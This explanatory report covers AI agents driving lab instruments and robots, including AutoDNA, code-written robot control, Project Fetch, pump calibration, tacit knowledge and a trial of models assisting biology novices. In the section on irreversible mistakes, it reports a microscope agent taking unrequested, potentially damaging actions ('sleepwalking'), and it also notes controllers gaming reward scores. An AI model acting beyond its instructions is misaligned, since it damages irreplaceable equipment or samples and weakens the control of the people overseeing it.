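The researchers compared 20 configurations of AutoLabs. The change that mattered most was giving it a reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem before answering, which cut errors in chemical amounts by more than 85% on complex tasks. When it also used several agents and repeated self-checks, AutoLabs scored above 0.89 out of 1 on difficult syntheses, on a measure that penalises both missing and unnecessary steps. The models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, so a current model would probably do better.

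The robot fully carried out only two of the five experiments, according to R&D World. The scores for the other three therefore measure how closely AutoLabs matched an expert's written procedure, not whether the chemistry worked.

A person reviews the steps before the robot runs them, but this safeguard is incomplete and depends on the reviewer's knowledge as well as their attention. Results improved when an expert engineer worked with AutoLabs, but the expert still missed some errors, including an unintended delay that disabled a timed experiment. When non-experts answered the system's questions, the results were less accurate than when it proceeded on its own.

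### Writing the commands as well

AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives models more of the work. Its agents search the literature, choose reagents, plan the procedure, write the control code and revise the plan after seeing the results. Its developers published it in *Nature* in November 2026. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, a 2025 preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues, describes an earlier version.

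Like MHS, AutoDNA describes each instrument in a form that a model can use. A thermal cycler, which heats and cools samples on a schedule, becomes a Python object with one function to set the temperature and another to start the reaction. An agent writes these descriptions from the technical documentation.

The preprint compares the agent's attempts to program a test for viral or other genetic material with and without the descriptions. Without them, the agent wrote only a general outline that no instrument could run. With them, it wrote working code, added a step to close the tubes before heating, and found that it had left out a transfer of reagents, without which the instruments would have heated and measured empty wells. Good descriptions also helped in Rai's tests with office tools.

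The descriptions also help when an instrument is busy. In one trial with three users, the heater was already in use, so the agent rewrote its program to use a free thermal cycler. Better scheduling cut the total time from 473 minutes to 304.

In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored data in DNA and read it back. In the preprint, 25 instruments carried out 9,365 steps in 163 hours to store and recover a 46-byte quotation. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026), a Japanese article about the system, reports that the version in Nature took 11,382 operations and recovered the data without errors.

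A run this long requires very reliable equipment. If a single failed operation ruined the result, the failure rate would have to be below about one in 16,000 for an even chance of completing all 11,382 operations. AutoDNA can tolerate some failures because its agents check results and its code for storing data includes error correction. But much of the credit belongs to the people who built the hardware.

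*Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes another laboratory that, like AutoDNA, connects agents to instruments without MHS. This one uses MCP. In three rounds, the laboratory found an enzyme that made 37% fewer sequencing errors than a commercial one.

### The work that people still did

The teams behind these systems call them autonomous, but people did different parts of the work in each:

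| | Setting up | During the work | Judging the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuEra | Built the test system, set safety limits | Reviewed each step of development | Decided what counted as proof |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Wrote instrument protocols and design rules | Prepared and loaded supplies, improved ingredients | Retested the best mixtures by hand |
| AutoLabs | Described the robot's limits, wrote the file converter | Clarified requests, chose options such as pipette tips | Compared steps with an expert's procedure |
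| AutoDNA | Built the laboratory | Restocked supplies, maintained instruments | Compared test results with manual ones |

Loading supplies is routine work that a laboratory could automate further, but improving them takes more knowledge. In the first round at Ginkgo, repeat measurements of the same mixture often differed widely. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, but staff had to test the liquids and find the causes. They diluted some liquids so that the instrument could dispense them accurately, and changed others that were forming solid particles. The typical variation on a plate fell to 17%, from more than 40% on some early plates.

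AutoDNA also has a physical problem. Its agents raised the success rate for adding each letter of DNA from 93% to about 98% by changing the chemicals and their concentrations. In a final test with eight letters, the rate averaged 97.7%, so about 83% of the strands were complete (0.977⁸). At that rate, only about 10% of 100-letter strands would be complete. Most of the errors are missing letters, which Wu and colleagues think happen because the magnetic beads that hold the DNA clump together. They still have to improve the beads' behaviour, and more accurate control code may not be enough.

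Judging a result can be harder than producing it. In 2023, the researchers behind A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in Berkeley, reported in Nature that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that they later corrected the paper, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. A laboratory looking for new materials has no correct answer to check its results against, as QuEra had with its laser's known wavelength.

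## Can a model control robots by writing programs?

Models that write code can now make robots do many tasks that require finding objects that have moved and adjusting when one slips, especially when the robot already has software for moving its joints and can wait for the model's output. Robots need these abilities in a workshop or kitchen, whereas a laboratory robot usually carries plates between fixed positions. Most of the evidence comes from simulators, and the tests on real robots are small.

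Code can control a robot in three ways. It can call skills the robot already has, such as "grasp". It can score another system's attempts as that system learns a new movement. Or it can read the sensors and command the motors through whatever software came with the robot.

### Calling ready-made skills

*Code as Policies* (2022), from Google's robotics researchers, gave a language model a few example commands with matching programs. When the model received a new command, it wrote Python that took positions from an object detector and passed them to the robot's control functions. If the furniture maker had such a robot and asked it to put a hinge in a tray, the program might look like this, with invented function names:

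```python
hinge = locate("hinge")          # position from the camera image
tray = locate("tray")
grasp(hinge)
move_above(tray, height=0.10)    # in metres
open_gripper()
```

The program sets the order of the steps, but it relies on `grasp`, a function somebody else wrote, for the hardest part, which is choosing where to put the fingers and getting them there without hitting anything. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of such systems, *When the World Is the Test Suite*, that a program can do only what its perception and control functions allow.

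In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much models depend on these functions by having 12 models write programs for seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and wiping up a spill. The models succeeded less often as the researchers replaced convenient functions with basic ones, such as a solver for joint angles. No model matched the human-written programs, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. But the comparison was uneven, because seven of the researchers, all with at least two years of experience programming robots, wrote the human programs and could debug them first, while each model had a single attempt.

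The models did better when they could read error messages and try again. They did worse with camera images added than with text alone, but a written description of what had changed in the scene helped. Fu and colleagues' own agent, which used these descriptions, a library of helper functions and several models proposing code in parallel, matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks.

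An agent can also debug a program in advance, so that the program runs without further changes. In *RHO* (2026), coding agents developed programs that completed 490 of 700 trials on the same seven tasks without calling a model to write or change code.

### Writing the score for another learner

Some movements are very hard to write down as steps. Nobody can easily list the joint angles for walking over rough ground, so engineers often use reinforcement learning, in which a controller tries many movements in a simulator and gradually favours those that earn a high score, or reward. A simple reward for walking might be

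reward = forward speed − 0.1 × tilt − 0.01 × motor effort

If a reward function penalizes effort too heavily, the robot learns to stand still. Engineers used to find good weights for these functions by trial and error, but *Eureka* (2023) used GPT-4 to write the functions instead. GPT-4 wrote 16 at a time, a simulator trained a controller with each, and GPT-4 received statistics from the training before writing the next batch. Its reward functions matched or beat human-written ones on 24 of 29 tasks (83%), all 9 in one group and 15 of 20 in the other. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Eureka as exceeding human experts on these 24 tasks, but the count apparently includes ties.

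A good score in a simulator doesn't guarantee good movement on a real robot. According to Li and colleagues, a controller trained with one of Eureka's rewards didn't move a real robot dog forward at all. A follow-up system, DrEureka, asked the model for safe behaviour and varied physical conditions such as friction during training. With its best controller, the robot walked at 1.83 metres a second, compared with 1.32 with a human-designed one.

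A controller can also earn a high score in a way nobody wanted. In a comparison of reward-writing methods that Li and colleagues describe, nine of 67 controllers for walking and crawling got high scores, and both human judges found all nine unnatural. This wouldn't show up in Eureka's statistics, so *RDA* (2026) has a model look at the trained movement as well as the numbers.

In Eureka, people chose which skill the robot would learn. *ELEVATE* (Liu, Corcodel and Zhao, 2026) left that choice to an agent running Claude Opus 5.5. The robot dog had an arm on its back and a controller for walking and reaching, but some targets on a wall were too high for it to reach. After several different programs failed for the same physical reason, the agent concluded that the robot needed a movement it hadn't learned. It wrote a reward and training schedule to teach the robot to rear up and brace its front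 feet against the wall, then trained a second controller to use the arm from that position.

On five tasks beyond the robot's original reach, average success was 98.4% to 100% in simulation, while coding agents that couldn't train new controllers failed. Without further training, the real robot retrieved an object from a rack in 18 of 20 attempts and moved one from the floor to the rack in 16 of 20. However, Liu and colleagues supplied the agent with the simulator, the training software and templates for the two kinds of controller it needed.

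### A robot dog and a beach ball

To run an unfamiliar machine, an agent must first work out how to connect to it. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) tested how much Claude helps people do this. In August 2025, the company randomly divided eight of its researchers and engineers, none with much robotics experience, into two teams of four and gave each team a robot dog. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller to make the dog bring a beach ball back to a patch of fake grass. Then they had to connect their own computers to the dog, read data from its camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), write a program to steer it, and make it fetch the ball by itself.

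The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the team without it completed six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. The other team abandoned the easiest method because of an incorrect claim online, and connected only after the organisers gave it a hint. Once connected to the camera, the other team wrote its steering program faster, but the program showed only occasional still images instead of live video.

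Claude's help didn't prevent ordinary mistakes. The team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, though the other team's table was less than five metres away. The command was valid, so the robot executed it, and an organiser had to grab the robot.

Before the experiment, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the work alone, and it couldn't even connect to the robot. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test with Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. The times for Opus 4.7 are averages of three trials.

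| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the four tasks both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 min 35 s |
| Time on all five tasks tested | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 min 7 s |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 wrote about a tenth as much code as the team that used Claude, but nearly as much as the team that didn't. Its program's small size is therefore less remarkable than it looks next to the assisted team's code. That team used Claude to try several approaches in parallel, and some of the resulting code was a distraction.

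Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program positioned the robot dog behind the ball to knock it home, but controlled the pushes poorly. A beach ball rolls off course easily, so the program has to detect the error, determine how the last push caused it and adjust the next one. People learned to do this with the handheld controller after some practice. The earlier tasks gave much clearer feedback, since a camera connection either delivers a picture or doesn't. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers later programmed the robot to fetch the ball autonomously, so the robot was capable of the task.

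The two phases are good evidence that models have become much faster at connecting to a commercial robot and writing basic software for it, but weak evidence about robotics more generally. Anthropic tested its own product, with only two human teams on one day and three trials of Opus 4.7. The dog came with working software for walking and balancing, so nobody had to control its legs joint by joint. The human times come from newcomers, who spent much of the day working out which instructions to trust. Somebody who had programmed the same robot before might have connected in minutes, so the result doesn't mean Claude is 38 times faster than a roboticist.

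### Seeing and moving with almost no ready-made functions

*OpenRUA* (Chu, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on more delicate work with robot arms. The agent had a terminal, some documentation, a few basic tools and access to ROS 2, software that many robots use to share sensor readings and accept commands. It had to work out what the robot could do, where the objects were and how to move. In 97% of episodes it wrote its own programs to process images or measure positions, and in about half it wrote a program that used sensor readings to correct the movement.

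With Claude Opus 5, the agent succeeded in 99.0% of trials on the seven tasks from *CaP-X*, outperforming the human-written programs. In March, no model had matched those programs in a single attempt, even with more convenient functions. Part of the improvement comes from letting this agent look at the result and try again, and from pausing the simulator while the model generated its response. The choice of model also mattered a great deal. On the longest tasks in another benchmark, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 72.5% with Opus 5 and 24.0% with the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

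The agent scored nearly perfectly on seven short tasks, but it succeeded only 28.1% of the time on new kitchen tasks with several steps. A learned controller did far worse, succeeding 5.0% of the time.

### Programs and learned control

Learned controllers of this kind include vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements without writing a program. Developers train a VLA on recorded demonstrations, so it can learn movements that nobody knows how to describe, but it may perform poorly in situations that the demonstrations didn't cover.

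The two approaches can perform almost equally well on familiar tasks. Li and colleagues cite a study in which agent-written programs scored 98.5% on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, while the best VLA-style controller scored 98.8%. Programs have an advantage when the task changes. LIBERO-PRO moves the objects or changes the goal, for example from putting a coffee pot on the stove to putting a frying pan there. Chu and colleagues' agent scored 87.0% across both kinds of change. Three well-known VLAs scored 0% to 1% when the goal changed.

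Those VLA scores are partly the result of a testing error. The benchmark's software took each instruction from a file name that still described the old goal, so it told the VLA to move the coffee pot, then marked it wrong for not moving the frying pan. With the correct instructions, one VLA scored between 11% and 61%, depending on the set of tasks. Programs still do better on average, but by less than the published scores suggest. Li and colleagues also point out that researchers have mostly compared programs and VLAs under the changes that favour programs.

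Programs suit navigation because code can calculate routes and distances. In *MobiAgent* (2026), an agent from the *CaP-X* project reached a radio in all ten trials but grasped it in only two. In Fu and colleagues' own test, even human-written programs reached the radio 88% of the time but picked it up only 36% of the time. These results show that grasping is the harder step for programs, but they don't show that VLAs are worse at navigation, because neither test included one.

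The main weakness of written programs has been handling that depends on contact, such as inserting a plug or pouring. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) attributes this partly to a mismatch between code, which works in separate steps, and movement, which is continuous and partly unpredictable. But better models and sensors have removed some of the difficulty. Li and colleagues describe a system that fitted a nut onto a peg in 9% of trials with Claude Opus 4.6 and 98% with Opus 5, using the same robot functions. In another study, one model's programs opened a drawer in ten of ten trials when they could read a force sensor, and in four without force data.

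Learned control still has an advantage with liquids. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), coding agents poured liquid into a cup in at most 40% of simulated attempts, while the best learned controller on a public leaderboard succeeded in 64%. The two sets of tests followed different procedures, and each agent had only five attempts. In Li and colleagues' tests with real plugs, one agent developed a program that plugged in a charger in 26 of 30 trials, but another failed to produce a program that could plug in an Ethernet cable even after 240 hours.

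A program can respond at once when an object slips, if its author planned for this. For example, it might open the gripper and try again whenever the fingers close on nothing. When something unexpected happens, the model has to look at the scene and decide again what to do. Ge and colleagues gave agents tools for complete movements, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Agents that decided what to do after each movement succeeded in 28 of 50 attempts, compared with 12 of 50 for agents that wrote the whole program in advance.

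Those extra decisions take time. One system that keeps calling its models took a median of 14 minutes per task. A robot arm can often hold still that long, but a drone can't. A VLA keeps choosing movements from new images, so it should correct small slips faster if its training included similar slips. However, the researchers who timed the programs didn't time a VLA for comparison. Practice can make programs much faster. In another study that Li and colleagues cite, an agent's first success at a task took 17 minutes, but the fixed program it eventually wrote needed about six seconds to generate its movements.

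The strongest recent result for code on real robots comes from AMP1, which has a model control an arm through Python without supplying a grasping skill. Li and colleagues report that it succeeded in 104 of 108 trials with Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 30 for a leading vision-language-action model (VLA). Unlike the VLA, AMP1 could recover automatically from robot errors, but it still succeeded in 94 trials without that feature.

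### Dividing the work

Programs and VLAs can also work together. The program tracks the task, selects the next step and checks the result, and it calls the VLA for movements such as grasping. Li and colleagues describe a 60-episode test in which a VLA alone succeeded in 32 episodes and a model writing code succeeded in 40. When the code called the VLA for grasping, the combination succeeded in 51.

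The benefit of a hybrid depends on how good each part is. One hybrid, Harness VLA, raised a VLA's score on LIBERO-PRO from 50.0% to 82.4%, but Chu and colleagues' agent reached 87.0% on the same tasks with a newer model and no VLA. With GPT-6 Astra as the controlling model, the hybrid scored 92.6%. A better programming model therefore improves hybrids too, and it isn't clear how long the VLA will remain worth including.

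Hybrids often fail when switching from one skill to the next. In one study in Li and colleagues' survey, a VLA skill for picking up an object succeeded 96.5% of the time when tested separately. When an agent chained such skills in ten longer tasks, it completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average. A major cause was that each skill had been trained on tidy starting positions, but the previous skill could leave an object tilted or partly hidden. Another hybrid uses a second agent to check the robot's wrist-camera view before each skill begins, and restores the scene if the previous step disturbed it. It completed 63.5% of a set of long tasks, compared with 23.1% for Harness VLA using the same VLA and coding model.

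## What do calibration, sensing and hands-on knowledge demand beyond code?

A robot can run its program exactly as written and still drop an object that the previous step left at an angle. Laboratory instruments have the same problem, though it is usually harder to see. Because a program specifies only what a machine should do, establishing what it did requires a measurement. Better models can deal with some causes of a wrong result, but others require better sensors, spare samples, more time, or know-how that nobody has written down.

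### A pump that delivers too little

Suppose a laboratory pump delivers slightly less liquid than the program requests. When the command is V microlitres (µL, millionths of a litre), the pump delivers

0.97V − 0.4 µL

The factor of 0.97 might come from a syringe that is narrower than the diameter set in the software, and the missing 0.4 µL from liquid that clings to the tip each time. A command for 5 µL delivers 4.45 µL, which is 11% low, while a command for 100 µL delivers 96.6 µL, only 3.4% low. If an agent uses this pump to mix 5 µL of a drug with 100 µL of water, the mixture comes out about 7.5% too weak. The software reports no error because the motor moved exactly the commanded distance.

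Calibration means measuring how a device's real output differs from the command and correcting for the difference. The agent can have the pump dispense water onto a balance, since a microlitre of water weighs about a milligram. Two readings, 4.45 mg and 96.6 mg, are enough to find the formula:

slope = (96.6 − 4.45) ÷ (100 − 5) = 0.97

offset = 4.45 − 0.97 × 5 = −0.4

The agent then reverses it to get the volume it wants:

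command = (wanted volume + 0.4) ÷ 0.97

Current models can easily do this algebra, but they can't do it without the readings. The readings also go out of date. Suppose that after a month the pump's seal has worn, and it now delivers 0.95V − 0.6 µL:

| Wanted | Delivered without correction | Corrected command | Delivered when new | Delivered after a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 µL | 4.45 µL | 5.57 µL | 5.00 µL | 4.69 µL (6.2% low) |
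| 100 µL | 96.6 µL | 103.51 µL | 100.0 µL | 97.7 µL (2.3% low) |

The code was right when the agent wrote it and hasn't changed since, so the agent has to weigh water again to discover the drift, just as the furniture maker needs a new test strip when she changes her printer's nozzle. A calibration made with water also may not hold for a thick protein solution. Calibration corrects only the average. If repeated deliveries of 5 µL vary between 4.5 and 5.5 µL, no formula will make the next one exact.

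### Correcting while the machine runs

So far the pump has worked in open loop, which means the program sends a command without checking the result. In closed-loop control, the program measures the result and uses it to correct the next command. If the pump always dispensed onto a balance, the program could find that only 4.45 µL had arrived and request the missing 0.55 µL.

Even a closed loop can need calibration. The uncorrected pump loses 0.4 µL on every delivery, so the request for 0.55 µL adds only 0.13 µL, and a request for the remaining 0.42 µL adds almost nothing. The program would keep sending requests while the total stayed about 8% low. The loop also depends on an accurate sensor. If the balance reads 2% too high, the program will stop 2% too early and report the correct amount.

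A feedback loop also has to be fast enough, because a delay leads to overcorrection. In a shower with a long pipe, the water is cold at first, so the bather turns the tap further, and by the time the warm water arrives the setting is far too hot.

Language models are slow by this standard. Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Microscopy Experiments through Large Language Model Agents*, connected four models to an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a tiny tip across it. The fastest model, Llama 3.3 70B, took an average of 6.9 seconds to respond, and the slowest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, took 17.3 seconds. Those models are now old, but even a much faster one couldn't keep up with electronic loops that run in microseconds.

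The usual solution is to let fast electronics run the loop and have the model choose its settings. The microscope has a loop of this kind, which moves the tip up and down to follow the surface. In its standard form, the correction has three parts:

correction = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of error

If the three settings P, I and D are too low, the tip lags behind the bumps, and if they are too high, it vibrates. Experts traditionally choose them by hand. Mandal and colleagues' agent system, AILA, tuned them by taking 45 images in 15 rounds. It compared scans of the same line in opposite directions, which should match. The similarity score, which is 1 for a perfect match, rose from between 0.39 and 0.77 at the start to about 0.82. A standard search algorithm did the optimization, so the model seems to have contributed mainly by starting the right tool.

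The Model Hardware Standard supports the same division of work. According to Anthropic, an agent can write a series of commands to a code file when devices have to act faster than it can reason. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked through a camera how the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the pattern. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser without a model, as QuEra's controller does for laser frequency. *Experiment automation agents* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer microscopy system that can either leave a whole procedure to an agent or run a fixed routine that calls a model only at certain points.

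Delay is therefore mainly a problem when an event the program's author didn't foresee needs a decision within a second or two. Speed alone also isn't enough. The robot dog's program handled the pushes badly, so it could have lost the beach ball even if it had reacted faster.

### What the sensors leave out

In Genentech's pilot of an automated protein test, Claude mistook errors caused by foaming samples for software bugs. Protein solutions foam easily, and a pipette that draws up foam takes in air instead of liquid. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* reports that Claude kept retrying the same software command to clear the bubbles until people explained that the code wasn't at fault.

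Retrying a failed command is often reasonable in software, where a busy server may respond the second time. But repeating a pipetting command doesn't clear foam, and it can stir in more air. The remedy has to be physical, such as drawing up the liquid more slowly or spinning the plate to burst the bubbles.

It isn't clear how much of this was a sensor problem. A camera above the plate might have shown the foam, but a technician would probably have suspected a physical cause after several identical failures, even without looking. Anthropic attributes the mistake to limits in Claude's spatial and physical reasoning, since Claude learns about the physical world through text and images. In the same pilot, Claude successfully adjusted the rate of liquid transfer for samples of different thickness, so it could handle a physical property when it knew to adjust for it. Neither account says how often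 Claude made the foam mistake.

Sensor data can also show features that aren't there. Small temperature changes make an atomic force microscope drift during a scan, which adds a false slope to the image. In one test by Mandal and colleagues, such distortions hid the edges of atomic steps on graphite. AILA fitted a curve to the background and subtracted it, then retuned the microscope until the steps were visible. But the same subtraction could flatten the image of a surface that really is curved, so somebody has to know roughly what shape to expect.

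### Mistakes that nobody can undo

While a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file, nobody can restore a broken microscope tip or a blood sample that a robot has used up.

Mandal and colleagues tested this risk on real hardware, with 100 microscope tasks. (A later version of the study appeared in Nature Communications as *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*.) The best model, GPT-4o, completed 65% of the tasks. Its most common mistake was faulty code, followed by straying from its instructions. In one case, it was told only to change the cantilever, the small arm that holds the tip, but it also moved the tip in ways that could have caused damage. The researchers call such unrequested actions "sleepwalking". Newer models write much better code, but that doesn't stop an agent from taking actions nobody requested.

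AILA can revise failing code up to 20 times. Repeated attempts do little harm when the code only analyses an image, but 20 attempts at lowering the tip could ruin both the tip and the sample, so the first attempt has to work when the sample can't be replaced.

To reduce the danger, the researchers withheld the documentation for critical operations, such as aligning the microscope's laser, where even a minor coding error could seriously damage the instrument. That makes a mistake less likely, but a model might still guess a command or remember it from training. A check in the driver is a stronger safeguard, though it covers only the faults that somebody anticipated. In safety tests at Carnegie Mellon, the Model Hardware Standard stopped six deliberately created faults before any hardware moved, according to Digital Trends.

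### Waiting for the experiment

Physical trials also take time that no program can remove. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, followed physicists in Glasgow who were measuring how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, which they wanted to use for mirrors in gravitational wave detectors. Before each run they pumped air out of a chamber for about two and a half hours, and a good crystal then had to vibrate for about 20 minutes. Even working day and night, they could have done only about eight runs a day, while a programmer can run a short test thousands of times in the same period.

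A visiting physicist from Moscow halved the pumping time, because a rougher vacuum was good enough for all but the final measurements. That would allow about 15 runs a day. A model that knew the subject well might suggest the same shortcut. But it couldn't shorten the 20-minute measurement, because the physicists were measuring the slow decay itself.

Automated labs can run experiments overnight, but people still have to deal with breakdowns. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that Berkeley's A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student gets an alert and tries to solve the problem from bed using the lab's cameras. In the lab's early days, the team attached a fake finger to one machine so that the robots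 could switch it on.

### Know-how that isn't in the manual

The visitor from Moscow belonged to a group that had reported very slow decay in sapphire for about 20 years, but no Western laboratory could match its results until 1999. The Glasgow team succeeded only after visiting Moscow and working beside him for a total of several weeks.

Collins, a sociologist of science, attributes the delay partly to tacit knowledge, an idea he credits to the physical chemist Michael Polanyi. He defines it as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on through personal contact but that nobody has put, or perhaps can put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions. The classic example is knowing how to ride a bicycle.

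His best-known case is an earlier study of the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser, fairly cheap to build, that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build one, and at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone. The laboratories that learned to build working lasers did so by visiting or telephoning a laboratory that already had one, or by taking on someone from it. One British group made what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

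In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes one thing the articles left out. The laser needs a large, heavy capacitor. The circuit diagram doesn't show where to place it, and anyone working from the diagram would naturally put it on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, which gave it too much inductance (resistance to a rapid change in current), and the laser wouldn't fire. People who had visited a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

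Information that people did pass on could also mislead. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found such electrodes impossible to make, while an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

Some of the missing knowledge could have been written down. The laboratories were competing, and a member of the Canadian team told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins also accepts that somebody could have reinvented the laser without help. The study is therefore good evidence that written accounts of a new technique are incomplete, but weaker evidence that some knowledge can never be written down.

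His later book *Changing Order* (1985) reports that nobody built a working laser with advice from a "middle man", according to *Collins*, an online overview. A model that has only read about a technique is also a middle man, though it may have read accounts by many people who have used it.

### Turning know-how into data

Tacit knowledge can become explicit. The trick to making a TEA laser work can now be stated in one sentence about keeping a wire short, and a model can pass that on to anyone who asks. Collins describes several ways a difficult procedure becomes routine. For instance, scientists may discover why a habit matters, or a manufacturer may build the whole procedure into a machine.

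Interviews like those for the Model Hardware Standard can speed this up. They should work well for facts an expert knows but has never had a reason to write down, but they work less well when neither the expert nor the interviewer realises that a detail matters.

In the sapphire experiments, for example, the crystal hung from a thread that needed a little grease. An editorial in Nature recounts that Western researchers struggled with various lubricants for years before they noticed that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. He might not have mentioned this in an interview. A camera would have recorded it, but somebody would still have had to pick it out from everything else he did that day.

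Repeated trials can then test which details matter. Ten details, each either present or absent, would give 1,024 combinations (2¹⁰), and an automated laboratory doing 15 runs a day would need more than two months to try them all. A well-designed experiment would need far fewer runs, but it could only test details that a person or a model had thought to include.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can help beginners learn laboratory skills. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in how to do the work. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use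 the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

The core sequence was growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Only four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three parts.

This result is very uncertain because there were only nine successes in total. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a large disadvantage to a large benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. A later statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that AI assistance would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The models of the time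 probably helped a little, but the results are also consistent with no effect.

Some of the trouble came from bad advice, as the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Newer models may get these right. Other difficulties were manual. The first task was to pipette small volumes with an average error and a variation of no more than 5%. So few people managed this at first that on the second day the researchers let them move on with 10%. The uncorrected pump, which was 11% low at 5 µL, would also have failed.

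Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Scientists usually learn to grow cells from a mentor, but 55.3% of the people without models learned to do it, compared with 68.8% of those with models. This was much better than the researchers had expected, so hands-on knowledge may be a weaker barrier for common techniques than for something as new as the TEA laser was.

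The trial tested advice to people, and no model controlled an instrument. An agent with a liquid handler wouldn't have had the beginners' unsteady hands, but it might have had trouble with foam, which a beginner can see. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent could run the same laboratory.

### What better models and better instruments could fix

Better models should help most when the information is available but the agent misreads it. They could suspect foam after the second failure, recommend the right reagent, write correct microscope code, choose experiments that rule out more possibilities at once, and ask experts better questions. They are less certain to reduce unrequested actions, because a more capable agent may still go beyond its instructions.

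Better instruments help when a relevant quantity isn't being measured. Beckman Coulter sells a liquid handler that moves droplets with sound. According to Pharmaceutical Manufacturer's *Beckman Coulter Life Sciences releases of Echo 650 Plus Series*, it checks how the liquid's surface responds before every droplet and selects a calibration for each well. If it works as the company claims, it would catch changes in the liquid that an occasional calibration with water would miss. Tecan, another maker of liquid handlers, offers agents that monitor instrument data and flag problems before a run fails (Buntz, 2026, *How Tecan uses NVIDIA’s BioNeMo Agent Toolkit to flag lab risks*). Fast electronics solve most of the delay problem.

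Other limits would remain even with a better model and a better robot. A laboratory can grow a thousand plates of cells at once, but each plate still needs a day in the incubator. An instrument can calibrate itself against a reference, but the reference also needs checking, just as the balance used to check a pump must itself be checked with a trusted weight. And if the robot spoils the one small tissue sample a patient gave, no improvement to the model or the robot can restore it.

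## Does progress in coding predict progress elsewhere?

Better models would remove some of the obstacles in offices, laboratories and workshops. Progress is easiest to measure in programming, and new models that score higher on coding tests usually score higher on other tests too. Whether progress in coding can be used to forecast progress elsewhere depends on why the scores rise together.

### Three reasons for scores to rise together

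Suppose a new model beats its predecessor at both programming and bookkeeping. Practice in programming may have caused the gain in bookkeeping, perhaps because tracing a program step by step helps a model learn to reconcile accounts. A general change, such as a larger network, may have improved both. Or the developer may have trained the model on both kinds of task, with neither helping the other.

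If coding practice improves a model's other abilities, a company that trains only on code will still get a model that is better at bookkeeping. If a general ability drives both skills, a higher coding score suggests better bookkeeping, unless the score rose only because of extra coding practice. If the developer trained each skill separately, bookkeeping will stop improving when the developer stops paying for bookkeeping exercises, however good the model gets at code.

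Comparing the scores of released models can't show whether progress in coding predicts progress elsewhere, because developers change model size, data and training methods at the same time. Answering the question requires experiments that change only the amount of code in the training data or only the size of the model, and tests on tasks that no developer has trained for.

### Adding code to the training data

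In *To Code, or Not to Code?* (2025), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues ran the first two kinds of experiment. They trained 64 small models from scratch, including one on 400 billion tokens of text and another on 200 billion tokens of code followed by 200 billion of mostly text. The model that started with code scored 8.8% higher than the text-only model on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language. The better-known figure of 8.2% comes from a model that started with half code and half text. Both are relative gains, so 8.2% would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

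This is direct evidence that training on code can improve other abilities, but more code wasn't always better. The researchers also trained six models with different shares of code. The model trained on 25% code had the best reasoning score, 3.4% higher than the model trained on none. The model trained only on code had the best coding score, about 2.6 times that of the 25% model, but its reasoning score was 18.3% lower than that of the model trained on no code.

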